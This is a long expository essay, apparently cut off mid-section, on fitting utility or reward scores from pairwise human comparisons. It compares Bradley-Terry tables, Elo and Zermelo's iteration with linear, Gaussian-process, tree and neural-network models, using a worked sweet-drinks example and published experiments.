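# Tables and neural networks for learning utility functions from human comparisons

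## The question and the model of choice that both answers share

A utility function gives each item in a collection a number, called its utility or score, with higher numbers for better items. The items can be meals, videos, medical outcomes or answers from a chatbot. Few people can write such numbers down reliably, but most can look at two items and say which they prefer. Researchers in psychology, economics and machine learning therefore often collect many of these comparisons and search for numbers that would account for them.

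There are two ways to store the result. A table, or tabular utility function, keeps one independent number for each item, much as a chess federation keeps one rating for each player. A learned function computes the number from a description of the item, using parameters that all items share. A neural network is one kind of learned function. AI developers use neural networks as reward models, which are learned utility functions used to train an AI system or select its behaviour. Anyone with comparison data has to choose between a table and a learned function, and it isn't obvious that a learned function is worth the added complexity.

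### An exchange on LessWrong

On 10 February 2022 Jan Kirchner, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience, posted *Inferring Utility Functions from Locally Non-Transitive Preferences* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He started from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which guarantees that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences among options and gambles meet a few consistency conditions. The proof also shows how to find the function. The first step is to list every elementary outcome and sort the list from worst to best. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of each outcome in between comes from finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person considers exactly as good. For example, if someone considers a mushroom risotto exactly as good as a gamble with a 55% chance of the best outcome and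 a 45% chance of the worst, the risotto has a utility of 0.55.

Kirchner thought the recipe hopeless in practice because the list of outcomes is endless, a single wrong answer can throw off a sorting algorithm, and nobody has the patience for thousands of questions about gambles. He avoided the endless list by using a toy domain, a short list of items with a known order. He replaced sorting with a statistical fit that tolerates mistakes, training a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network made of successive layers of weighted sums) on comparisons between pairs of items.

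After 20,000 training steps, the network's error on the comparisons was close to zero, and its scores rose by roughly equal amounts from one item to the next. Training time seemed to grow in proportion to the length of the list, though Kirchner had expected faster growth. When he made 10% of the choices random, the network still recovered the right order. When he made some of the choices non-transitive, so that the preferences formed a loop, the network produced what he judged a reasonable approximation, with scores closer together near the loop.

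Two commenters questioned the use of a neural network. One, whom Kirchner addressed as Eric, suggested learning a table instead, since there were so few possible inputs. He wrote that a table is the largest function space one can have and would presumably be much easier to train. Charlie Steiner asked what advantage a network had over a simple algorithm like Elo, the rating system used in competitive chess. Elo is also a table, with one number per player, and it adjusts both players' numbers after each game.

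Kirchner told Eric that the network was "total overkill" for the example and that he had used one to show the link with the setting where people usually apply preference learning. He conceded to Steiner that an Elo-like baseline would have been good to have, but he maintained that networks generalise better. Elo gives every new item the same starting score, such as 1500 in chess, even when the new item lies midway between two old ones. A network can use the new item's similarity to the old ones.

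The experiment does not test that claim. The post reports how well the network fitted the comparisons and whether it recovered the order of the list, but a table could have done both. Kirchner never tested the network on an item held back from training. So the commenters were right about the experiment. Kirchner's reply may well be correct, but it needs other evidence.

Eric also doubted that the choice of architecture matters very much. He argued that in practice the expensive part is gathering the preferences, and that the most likely failures come from training an AI system's behaviour at the same time as its reward model. But if each comparison costs money, a method that can generalise from one item to others is more attractive, provided it generalises correctly. Eric allowed that questions about architecture could become more interesting with much more complicated inputs. The obvious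 case is the endless list of outcomes that Kirchner had set aside, which a table cannot cover because it needs a row for every outcome.

### From scores to probabilities

Tables and networks produce scores differently, but both methods then use the scores in the same way. For example, suppose a person tastes sweetened drinks in pairs and says each time which is better.

| Drink | Spoonfuls of sugar | Results |
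|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | beat B in 3 of 4 comparisons |
| B | 2 | lost to A in 3 of 4, beat C in 3 of 4 |
| C | 1 | lost to B in 3 of 4 comparisons |
| D | 4 | never compared |
| E | 10 | never compared |

The person does not give the same answer every time, so a rule that the higher score always wins would contradict the data. Kirchner dealt with this by treating each tasting as a noisy reading. An item has a true utility u, and on any given occasion the person perceives u plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the difference between two readings is also normal, and the probability that a seems better than b is

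P(a beats b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The normal curve is awkward to compute with, so Kirchner swapped it for the logistic function, which has nearly the same shape:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

With the scales matched, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point. The logistic form is exact if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal but is skewed. The logistic model is called the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s. Equivalently, each item has a positive strength p = exp(u), and a beats b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)), so an item three times as strong as its rival wins three times in four.

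Drink A beat drink B in 3 of 4 tastings, or odds of 3 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so the gap that matches this record exactly is ln 3, or about 1.10. The Elo system uses the same formula with powers of 10 instead of e and a scale factor of 400, which makes the gap about 191 Elo points.

### The loss, and what it leaves open

To fit the model, one searches for the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. In machine learning the usual way to put this is as a loss, a penalty that training tries to shrink. The penalty for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. For the Bradley–Terry model this works out as

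loss = log(1 + exp(u(worse) − u(better))),

where "better" means the item that the person picked. If the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the item the person picked is ahead by 2, the loss falls to about 0.13, and if it is behind by 2 the loss rises to about 2.13. Being confidently wrong costs far more than being confidently right saves.

That asymmetry stops the scores of A and B from drifting apart. Over their four tastings, the average loss is 0.69 with a gap of zero, 0.56 with a gap of 1.10, and 0.63 with a gap of 2, where the one tasting that B won adds a large loss. The loss is lowest when the gap reproduces the 3-in-4 record, at about 1.10. If A had won all four, the loss would keep shrinking as the gap grew, and the size of the gap would depend on when training stopped. The comparisons in Kirchner's first result were error-free, so the equal steps between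 his items come from the network and its training, and we can't infer from them whether anyone prefers the fifth item to the fourth as strongly as the fourth to the third.

An average loss of 0.69 is also a useful baseline, since a model that gives every comparison even odds would score that. Eric had observed that some utility function always fits best, however inconsistent the preferences are, so there is no clear point at which inference becomes impossible. Kirchner suggested in reply comparing the fitted function with a coin flip for every comparison. If the function predicts new answers no better than the coin flip, the fitting has recovered no information about the preferences, whether the function is stored as a table or a network.

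The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every drink's score leaves u(A) − u(B), every predicted probability and the loss unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores. A convention fixes that level. For instance, setting B to zero puts A at 1.10 and C at −1.10. Scores from two separate fits have no common zero, so comparing a drink's 1.10 in one with a meal's 0.80 in the other is meaningless.

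Multiplying every score by the same number does change the Bradley–Terry model's predictions. Doubling the scores, for example, widens the gap between A and B from 1.10 to 2.20 and raises the higher-scored option's predicted record from 3 wins in 4 to 9 in 10. The unit of measurement in this model comes from how often people contradict themselves. By contrast, multiplying the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities in Kirchner's recipe by any positive number doesn't change any choice between gambles.

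Kirchner hoped to infer the distances between utilities from how often people confuse two outcomes, without needing the questions about gambles. This can work only where people confuse outcomes more often when they are closer in value.

People offered a choice between £101 and £100 almost always take the £101. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives the two options widely separated scores, although the extra pound is worth very little. The gap between two scores measures how reliably people choose one item over the other, and interpreting it as how much better that item is requires a further assumption.

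More fundamentally, the model assumes that each item has a single number. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their preferences form a loop, and no three numbers agree with all the choices. Kirchner later remarked that his kind of reward model averages out accidental mistakes and gives every member of a consistent loop the same value, so the loop is lost. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) generalises an older statistical method so that it can represent preferences that no ranking of the items could produce. Its experiments on simulated and real data support the conjecture that such preferences are ubiquitous in real data. If so, replacing a table with a network that still gives each item one score does not help.

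### Why a smaller space of functions can be an advantage

Eric's phrase about the largest function space contains most of the argument both for and against tables. For the five drinks, a table can hold any five numbers. No other method that gives each drink one score can fit the comparisons better, because any scores it produced could be copied into a table.

A learned function takes an item's features as input, which are a list of numbers describing the item. For the drinks, the list might have one entry, the number of spoonfuls of sugar. For a sentence, it might have thousands and is then usually called an embedding. A neural network passes the features through layers, whose weights are the parameters that training adjusts. Because all items share these weights, training on a comparison between A and B also changes the scores of C and every other drink, including drinks that have never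 been compared. In a table, the same comparison affects C's score only through C's own comparisons with other drinks.

Many different functions of sugar give A, B and C exactly the scores 1.10, 0 and −1.10. At four spoonfuls, some keep rising and others turn down. The data don't determine which of these functions is learned, so it depends on the learning method's inductive bias. In a separate discussion of learning in the brain, Kirchner located inductive bias in the learning rule, the network's architecture or its initial weights. He also discussed his correspondent's example of the convolutional network, an architecture for images that links each unit only to a small neighbourhood of the picture. He wrote that networks without that restriction had not been great at classifying images, and that the locality constraint made it possible to learn in a reasonable time. The restricted network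 does better because the functions it can't express are mostly bad guesses about pictures.

Any advantage a network has over a table comes from ruling out or disfavouring some assignments of scores. Whether that helps depends on how well its inductive bias and the features suit the items.

### Three things people mean by "generalise"

Kirchner's claim that networks generalise better can mean different things, and a table fares differently under each of them.

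One meaning of generalisation is predicting the result for a new pair, that is, two known items that nobody has yet compared with each other. The person in the example never tasted A against C, but a table can still make a prediction because the person has compared both drinks with B. The odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C. In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along the chain, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or nine times in ten. This still counts as generalisation, though it needs no features, only a chain of comparisons that links the two items. Showing that a network predicts unseen pairs of familiar items therefore doesn't show that it can do anything a table can't.

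A new item is one that appeared in no comparison, like drink D with its four spoonfuls of sugar. The table has no result from which to work out D's score, so any number entered in its row is a convention. Suppose new items start at the average, which is zero if B sits at zero. The table then predicts that A will beat D three times in four, and it would predict the same if D had two and a half spoonfuls or none, because the score given to D doesn't depend on its sugar or on anyone's taste. A function of sugar can at least use the fact that D is A with one more spoonful. Its prediction may still be wrong, especially for a drink like E, whose ten spoonfuls are far outside the range that anyone tasted. If more sugar won in every comparison used to fit the function, those comparisons give no evidence about where sweetness becomes sickly.

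A new domain has items of a kind absent from training. A function of sugar learned from sweet drinks can still score soups, because the spoonfuls of sugar in each bowl can be counted, but this relies on the assumption that people judge soup as they judge sweet drinks. A table would have no scores for the soups until somebody compared them.

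## Fitting a table of scores

Fitting a table starts with the comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a link between any two items that somebody compared. In the drinks example, A is linked to B and B to C, while D and E have no links. A graph is connected if a path of links leads from every item to every other. The graph of all five drinks is not connected, but the graph of A, B and C is, so the fit can begin with those three.

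### Maximum likelihood

Statisticians use the term maximum-likelihood estimation for finding the scores with the lowest total loss. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that a table is a form of logistic regression. For a tasting of A against B, the input is a row of numbers with 1 in A's column, −1 in B's and 0 everywhere else. The loss is therefore convex, so a search can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Searches that start from different guesses will arrive at the same scores, as long as a lowest point exists. Training a neural network on the same comparisons doesn't guarantee this.

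At the lowest point, each item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Drink B won four of its eight tastings, so the fitted scores must give it exactly four expected wins. No known formula yields such scores directly, but Zermelo found a way to reach them by repetition. It works with the strengths p = exp(u), and each round replaces the strength of item i with

new p(i) = wins(i) / Σ [ n(i, j) / (p(i) + p(j)) ],

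where n(i, j) is the number of times i met j and the sum runs over all of i's opponents.

Every drink starts at a strength of 1. A won three tastings and met B four times, so its new strength is 3 / (4/2) = 1.5. B's sum has two terms, one for A and one for C, so its new strength is 4 / (4/2 + 4/2) = 1. C's is 1 / (4/2) = 0.5. The odds on A against B are 1.5 to 1 after this first round. They rise to 2 after the second round, 2.36 after the third and 2.98 after the tenth, approaching the observed 3 to 1.

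The overall level again has to be fixed by convention, usually by dividing the strengths by their geometric mean after each round, which makes their product 1 and the scores sum to zero. The strengths then settle at 3, 1 and 1/3, and the scores at 1.10, 0 and −1.10.

Zermelo's method reaches the best fit from any positive starting point, but it can be slow. M. E. J. Newman published a rearranged version in 2023 that usually needs far fewer rounds. In the drinks example, it gives the exact answer in the second round if the program immediately uses each drink's new strength to calculate the next drink's. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, found that Newman's version can fail to converge if the program instead updates all the items at once.

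Elo skips the repeated passes and adjusts the scores after each result. The winner's score rises by a step size times one minus the probability the model gave to that win, and the loser's score falls by the same amount. If the step size is 0.1 and A is 1.10 ahead of B, the model gives A a 75% chance of winning. Another win then raises A's score by only 0.025, while a loss lowers it by 0.075. Three wins and a loss roughly cancel, so on average A stays where maximum likelihood would put it. Fang and colleagues describe the Elo update as one step of stochastic gradient descent, a common method for training neural networks, on the Bradley–Terry loss. Elo's scores keep changing with every new result, which is a drawback for a fixed set of tastings but useful for chess players, whose strength changes.

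Nobody compared A with C, but the fitted scores put A 2.20 ahead, which matches the earlier prediction that A would win nine times in ten. The exact probability depends on the logistic curve. The normal curve that Kirchner started from would give 0.91, and any model in which the probability of winning rises with the score difference gives at least 0.75. Simpler methods that only count wins, such as the Borda count used in voting, do not use this kind of indirect evidence.

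### When no finite best fit exists

If B had never beaten A, Zermelo's update for A would be 4 / (4 / (p(A) + p(B))), which simplifies to p(A) + p(B). Every round would add B's strength to A's, and A's score would climb without limit. An item that never wins has a strength of zero after one round, so its score is minus infinity.

A single finite best fit exists exactly when a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) state this condition in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, and it goes back to Zermelo and to a 1957 proof by L. R. Ford. For the drinks, the chain from C to A consists of C's one win over B and B's one win over A. If either of these two upsets, out of eight tastings, had gone the other way, there would be no single finite best fit.

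The condition can also fail in ways that are hard to spot from individual records. Every player in a strong chess club may have lost to a clubmate, but if none has ever lost to an outsider, the gap between the club's scores and everyone else's has no finite estimate.

A disconnected graph causes a different problem. Suppose someone compares drinks with drinks and soups with soups, but never a drink with a soup. Adding 5 to every soup's score leaves the loss unchanged, so infinitely many fits tie for best, and more comparisons of the same sort won't change that.

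The standard fix is a prior, an assumption about the scores made before seeing the data. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) uses a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. This adds a penalty to the total loss equal to the sum of the squared scores divided by 2σ². The penalised loss has exactly one lowest point, whatever the results were and whichever pairs were compared.

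But finite scores aren't necessarily informative. If we fit only A and B, and A wins all four tastings, the fitted probability that A beats B depends on σ: it is 0.99 with σ = 10 and 0.81 with σ = 1. For the soups and drinks, the penalty makes the scores within each group average zero, so the average soup and the average drink get the same score, even for someone who can't stand soup.

### The default score of an untasted drink

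Drink D is in the same position as the soups, except that its group has only one member. Its score affects only the penalty, which is smallest at zero, so the prior gives D a score of zero, the average starting score assumed earlier.

A weak prior such as σ = 10 lowers A's score only from 1.10 to 1.08, so the table still predicts that A will beat D three times in four. It predicts the same for A against B, but that prediction is based on four tastings, while the prediction for D is based on a guess that D is average. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which prediction is based on tastings.

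An uncertainty estimate does show the difference. A Bayesian fit keeps the whole range of scores that are plausible given the prior and the data, instead of only the best ones. For D this range is the prior, with a standard deviation of 10, so D could be far better than A or far worse. Averaging the prediction over all the plausible scores gives A a probability of about 0.55 against D and leaves its probability against B close to 0.75. A published table should therefore include an interval for each score, or at least the number of comparisons behind it.

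### Preference loops

If A were also tasted directly against C, the results could contradict the table. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the exact test. Scores can reproduce the observed log odds only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed path in the comparison graph. Going from A to B to C gives 1.10 + 1.10 = 2.20, so the log odds from C back to A must be −2.20, which means that A must beat C nine times in ten. If A and C instead won two tastings each out of four, the log odds between them would be zero and the total would be 2.20, so no scores could reproduce the results.

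The loss is still convex and has best-fitting scores: 0.34 for A, 0 for B and −0.34 for C. However, these scores fit none of the three records well. They give A a 0.58 probability of beating B, although A won three-quarters of their comparisons, and a 0.67 probability of beating C, although A and C each won half of theirs.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to measure the conflict. The Hodge decomposition splits the log odds into a part that comes from a utility function and a cyclic part that runs around loops. In this triangle, the cyclic part is the surplus of 2.20 shared equally between the three legs, or 0.73 each. Subtracting it leaves A ahead of B and B ahead of C by 0.37 each, and A ahead of C by 0.73. These gaps are consistent up to rounding and give scores of 0.37, 0 and −0.37. The calculation is an ordinary least-squares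 regression. Xing proves that the Bradley–Terry fit approaches the same scores when the log odds are small, and the two are close even here.

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part as a check on the ranking. If it is large, the data have no sensible overall order. They also separate conflicts within triangles from conflicts that appear only around longer loops. For example, a panel of gourmets' preferences might form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all of the gourmets prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. Most of the conflict would then be within triangles, so one could trust the ranking of the two groups but not the order within each.

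If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the log odds are entirely cyclic. They have no utility part, so every member of such a loop gets the same score, as Kirchner remarked.

One could instead look for the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. For a pure loop of three, that means keeping two of the preferences and reversing the third, but the data give no reason to reverse one rather than another. Finding the best order is also a much harder calculation, since 20 items can be put in more than two quintillion orders. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair has been compared, so no known method solves every case quickly as the list grows. Fast methods can get as close to the best order as one likes, though the time they need may rise steeply with the precision.

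The two approaches can disagree even when the majorities contain no loop. In an example from Xing, A is truly better than B and B is truly better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily. With one choice of numbers, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. This case seems to me more worrying in practice, since checking for circular majorities would not reveal it.

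Xing measured the cyclic part in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. After dropping ties and pairs with few votes, the data had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds (the sum of their squares, weighted by votes), against 2.5% expected from chance alone. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time, although the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can produce loops that no individual voter has. The practical effect was tiny, as the best table lost 0.0034 bits per vote, where a fair coin flip carries one bit. Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic conjecture that inconsistent preferences are ubiquitous. Xing's result suggests a much smaller problem, but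 both can be true if the loops are common and small.

Like a table, a neural network that gives each item one score can't represent loops, because u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to zero. A model that can represent loops has to evaluate both items together. The simplest option is to store a number for every pair, which for 32 chatbots means 496 numbers, compared with 31 free ones in a table of scores. But such a list can't predict A against C from their results against B without further assumptions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses an intermediate approach for language models, combining a Bradley–Terry score for each answer with a separate cyclic term that depends on the embeddings of both.

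### Checking a table

A table can hold any scores for its items, and it is easy to check. To find out why B has a score of zero, one can look up its eight tastings, add up the wins that the scores predict and confirm that they come to four. If one of those tastings is a recording error, one can delete it, run the fit again and see which scores move. A neural network has no single parameter for B that one could look up in this way. Fageot and colleagues prove that a table with a normal prior is also monotone, meaning that an extra win never lowers the winner's score.

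The list of items can be long. One of the datasets that Fang and colleagues collect has about 21,000 YouTube videos and 1.13 million comparisons, so each video appears roughly 100 times on average. A computer can fit a table of that size without much trouble.

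## Fitting a function that can score new items

A table that stores a score for each of 21,000 videos has no score for a newly uploaded one. A learned function can compute a score from the new video's features, but only if those features include information relevant to what people like. This condition is easy to overlook because one can train a neural network on comparisons without giving it that information.

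### A table is a linear model

The simplest learned function is a linear score, which is a weighted sum of an item's features:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Suppose each drink's features are a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in the drink's own place and a 0 everywhere else. A is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and so on. A's weighted sum is then w₁ and B's is w₂, so each drink has its own free number, as it does in a table. Fageot and colleagues likewise describe the ordinary Bradley–Terry table as the special case of their linear model in which the feature matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

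A one-hot code identifies a drink without describing it. The codes of any two different drinks are equally far apart, so D is no closer to A than to C. Replacing the linear score with a neural network doesn't help. D's place in the list held a 0 in every tasting used for training, so the weights leading from that place never affected a prediction, and training didn't change them. The network's score for D therefore depends on their random initial values. That score is noise, though it may look more informative than a table's default of zero.

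A linear model with inputs of 0s and 1s can score new items if the inputs record something the new items share with old ones. Fageot and colleagues give the example of coding a YouTube video by its channel, with a 1 in the channel's place and 0s elsewhere. All videos on a channel then get the same score, including new videos if the channel is already known.

So Kirchner's claim that networks generalise better holds only if the network has informative features. His post does not describe how he coded the items. If he used one-hot codes, his network was an indirect way of fitting a table. If he fed in each item's position in the list, the input already contained the order that the network had to find, and a straight line would have been enough. The equal steps between his fitted scores don't show which coding he used. A straight line through the positions produces equal steps. A table also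 produces them after its first update if all scores start at zero and every pair is compared equally often, because each item has one more win and one fewer loss than the item below it.

### How one comparison changes every other score

These models differ mainly in how much the result of comparing two items affects the scores of the other items, and a formula gives the size of that effect.

Suppose a training step uses the comparison "a beats b", to which the model currently gives probability p. The loss is log(1 + exp(u(b) − u(a))). Raising u(a) slightly reduces this loss at a rate of 1 − p, and raising u(b) increases it at the same rate. Let ∇u(a) be the gradient of a's score, a list showing how much that score changes when each parameter increases a little. Gradient descent with step size η then changes the parameters by

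η(1 − p)[∇u(a) − ∇u(b)].

To find the effect on any item c, multiply this change, entry by entry, by the gradient of c's score and add up the results:

change in u(c) = η(1 − p)[K(c, a) − K(c, b)],

where K(x, y), the kernel, is the inner product of ∇u(x) and ∇u(y). Two items have a large K if parameter changes that raise one score also raise the other. The factor 1 − p makes the step small when the model already expected the result. The bracket makes c's score rise if c resembles the winner more than the loser, by the model's own standard of resemblance. The formula is exact for a linear score. For a network it holds approximately when the step is small, because the gradients themselves change as the parameters move.

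In a table, K is 1 for an item with itself and 0 for any two different items. This gives the Elo update, in which the winner's score rises by η(1 − p), the loser's score falls by the same amount, and no other score changes.

For a linear score, K is the inner product of the two lists of features. Suppose sugar is the only feature, measured in spoonfuls relative to B's two, so that A is 1, B is 0, C is −1, D is 2 and E is 8. If all scores start at zero and the step size is 0.1, one win for A over B raises A's score by 0.05, lowers C's by 0.05 and raises D's by 0.10. The largest change is to E, which nobody has tasted and whose score rises by 0.40.

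Counting sugar from zero spoonfuls instead adds 0.10 to all five changes but doesn't change the differences between scores. B's score then rises even though B lost. With other features, a winner's score can fall, a problem discussed in the next section.

With the channel code, K is 1 for two videos on the same channel and 0 otherwise. Comparing two videos a and b on the same channel doesn't change this model's scores, because K(c, a) and K(c, b) are equal for every video c.

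For a neural network, K is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. They showed that K barely changes during training if the layers are extremely wide, so its starting value determines what the network will learn. K does change in networks of ordinary width, as the layers come to represent items differently, but the wide case is still useful for checking the argument about one-hot codes. With random starting weights, an extremely wide network has the same K for every pair of different codes, since no pair is more alike than any other. K(c, a) therefore equals K(c, b) for any item c other than a and b, so comparing a with b doesn't change c's score, just as it wouldn't in a table.

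### Linear scores

Statisticians added item features to the Bradley–Terry model long before anyone trained a reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces scores that are linear in these features to a 1973 paper by Springall. It gives the example of a sports analyst who can use a new team's line-up or funding to rate it. Fitting the model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two items' features. The loss is convex, as it is for a table, but the model has one weight per feature instead of one score per item.

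The function for the drinks has a single weight. A has one spoonful more than B, and B has one more than C. A beat B three times in four, and B beat C equally often, so a weight of ln 3 (1.10) per spoonful reproduces both records and fits the eight tastings as well as the table does. It also gives D a score of 2.20, and so a 0.75 chance of beating A. E has seven spoonfuls more than A, so its odds of beating A are 3 to the power 7, or 2,187 to 1, a probability of 0.9995. If people dislike very sweet drinks, this near-certain prediction is wrong, and nothing in the fit would reveal the error.

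Some of that confidence comes from treating the weight as known, when we estimated it from only eight tastings. Suppose instead that every weight was equally plausible beforehand, and we average the predictions over all weights in proportion to how well each explains the results. D's chance of beating A stays at 0.75, while E's falls from 0.9995 to about 0.93. This is better, but it accounts only for uncertainty about the line's slope and still assumes that the relationship is a line.

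Adding the square of the sugar as a second feature lets a linear score represent a peak. With these tastings, though, the fitted scores of A, B and C lie on a straight line, so the best fit gives the squared term a weight of zero and the predictions for D and E stay the same. Splines, which join short polynomial curves smoothly, are even more flexible. Sun and colleagues note that De Soete and Winsberg used them in a model of this kind in 1993.

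Linearity is a stronger assumption when the items are sentences. Kirchner had hoped to work out the utilities of a few basic outcomes and get the rest by addition, using an embedding of language. He had in mind the finding that in some word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A commenter objected that the pleasure of having both chocolate and vanilla ice cream isn't the sum of the two separate pleasures. Kirchner agreed, but suggested that a suitably built embedding might place the combination somewhere other than the sum of its parts, so that a linear score could still work. He was very uncertain about this. The embedding would have to reflect how tastes combine before anyone had collected a preference.

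### Gaussian processes and trees

A Gaussian process replaces the formula with the assumption that the scores of all possible items have a joint normal distribution, in which similar items have highly correlated scores. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani applied the method to preferences in 2005.

Suppose the correlation between two drinks' scores is exp(−d²/8), where d is the difference in spoonfuls. The correlation is then 0.88 for drinks one spoonful apart and 0.002 for drinks seven apart. If the curve has to pass through the fitted scores of A, B and C, its most plausible value for D is 1.56, which gives D a 0.61 chance of beating A. E is so far from the tasted drinks that its predicted score is practically zero, the average before any tasting, and A should beat it three times in four. For E, the Gaussian process gives essentially the same answer as the table, and its uncertainty is as large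 as it was before the first tasting.

Someone has to choose how quickly the correlation falls with distance or estimate it from the comparisons, which is hard to do with only three drinks. The standard calculation also becomes slow with many items, since its running time grows with the cube of their number. But the method can handle many kinds of data. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers cases where we see only which options a person selected from a larger set. It also describes learning a function of two items at once, an approach that grew out of economists' models of non-transitive preferences.

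A table can use similarity between items without any features. Fageot and colleagues add a penalty of ½λ(u(a) − u(b))² for each pair of items that someone has marked as similar, where λ is the strength of the similarity. If we link D to A with λ = 1 and keep the weak prior with σ = 10, D's best score is 99% of A's. The table can now score an untasted drink, but only because a person supplied the link.

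A decision tree sorts items into groups by questions such as "does it have more than 2.5 spoonfuls?" and gives every item in a group the same score. Here A, D and E would share a group, so both untasted drinks would have an even chance against A. Programs usually add up the scores from many trees, but the total score is still constant above the highest threshold. Trees suit preferences that change abruptly at a threshold, and people can read their rules, which is why researchers have tried them as reward functions in control tasks.

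Each of A, B and C gets the same score from every method in the following table. The last row is a curve made to match those scores. It equals the linear score minus 0.2(s − 1)(s − 2)(s − 3), where s is the number of spoonfuls, and the subtracted part is zero for all three tasted drinks.

| Method | Chance that D beats A | Chance that E beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Table, with new items at zero | 0.25 | 0.25 |
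| Linear score | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Gaussian process | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear score minus a cubic | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Every row has the same loss on the eight tastings, so choosing between them requires either tastings of D and E or some knowledge about sugar.

### Neural networks trained on comparisons

Backgammon has far too many positions for a table. In the late 1980s Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network to choose moves, using pairs of positions that a player could reach with the same roll of the dice, each labeled with an expert's choice. He found that if he built the network from two matching halves, one for each position, its choices always formed a consistent ranking. His program Neurogammon, trained this way, won the backgammon event at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989. In 2005 Christopher Burges and colleagues brought the method to web search with RankNet,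 a network that scores pages from their features and learns from pairs of pages found for the same query, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Not every model called a neural network can score new items. For example, *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (Fujii, 2023) mentions a 2008 model by Menke and Martinez that had a single layer with two fixed inputs and updated individual ratings much as Elo does.

Fujii's own network is a modern version of the same design. Copies of one network with identical weights score the items in a comparison, and the scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula. An earlier project by Li and colleagues on the beauty of images first fitted a table, then trained a network to reproduce the table's predicted win rates. Fujii objects that the table may have no finite best fit, and that the second step can't give less weight to images with few comparisons. Training the network directly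 on the comparisons avoids both problems.

Fujii tested the network on items held back from training, which Kirchner's experiment did not do. The data were 50,000 simulated battles between 800 Pokémon, which are video game creatures. Each creature's features were six numerical stats, such as attack and speed, and a list of 0s and 1s marking its types. Fujii set aside a quarter of the creatures (200) along with every battle they took part in, then trained on the rest. The network's scores for the unseen creatures had a correlation of 0.95 with ratings fitted to all the battles, including theirs. A table fitted only to the training battles would have given all 200 the same score.

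This is good evidence that a function of informative features can score new items, and weaker evidence that the function should be a neural network. Fujii doesn't report how a linear score of the same features would have done, and the stats may make the problem easy. Changing the type of an invented creature with every stat at 100 moved its score only between 8.52 and 8.67. The network did distinguish between two creatures whose stats both totaled 570. It scored them 6.28 and 9.84, which implies odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the second. But the second was nearly twice as fast, and a linear score with a large weight on speed might separate them just as well.

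Another of Fujii's experiments used images, which are harder to score with a linear function of the raw features. The network learned from pairs of handwritten digits which image showed the higher number. Each of the 60,000 training images appeared in only two comparisons, far too few to score each image reliably on its own. Yet the scores of images outside the training set rose with the digit, averaging 0.06 for zeros, 2.83 for ones, 6.41 for twos and 21.85 for nines. The gaps between the averages are uneven although the digits are equally spaced. The only errors came from hard-to-read handwriting, so the gaps depend on how easily the network confuses two digits and on how long it was trained.

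Fujii also tried an unfair version, in which the left-hand image had an advantage, and placed a second small network between the scores and the predicted choice to learn the size of that advantage. The combination predicted 93.7% of the results correctly, but the scores were reversed, averaging 35.71 for zeros and 0.08 for nines. The second network had learned to reverse them again. Fujii fixed this with a skip connection, which passes the scores around the second network and adds them back to its output. Accuracy rose only to 94.6%, but the scores were now in the right order. Anyone who wants to use the scores themselves, and not just predict choices, should check them for reversal whenever a flexible component sits between the scores and the choice.

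### The inductive biases of networks

Any network large enough to fit the digit comparisons could also fit them with the labels shuffled at random. The trained network does well on new images, so training must lead it to some fits rather than others.

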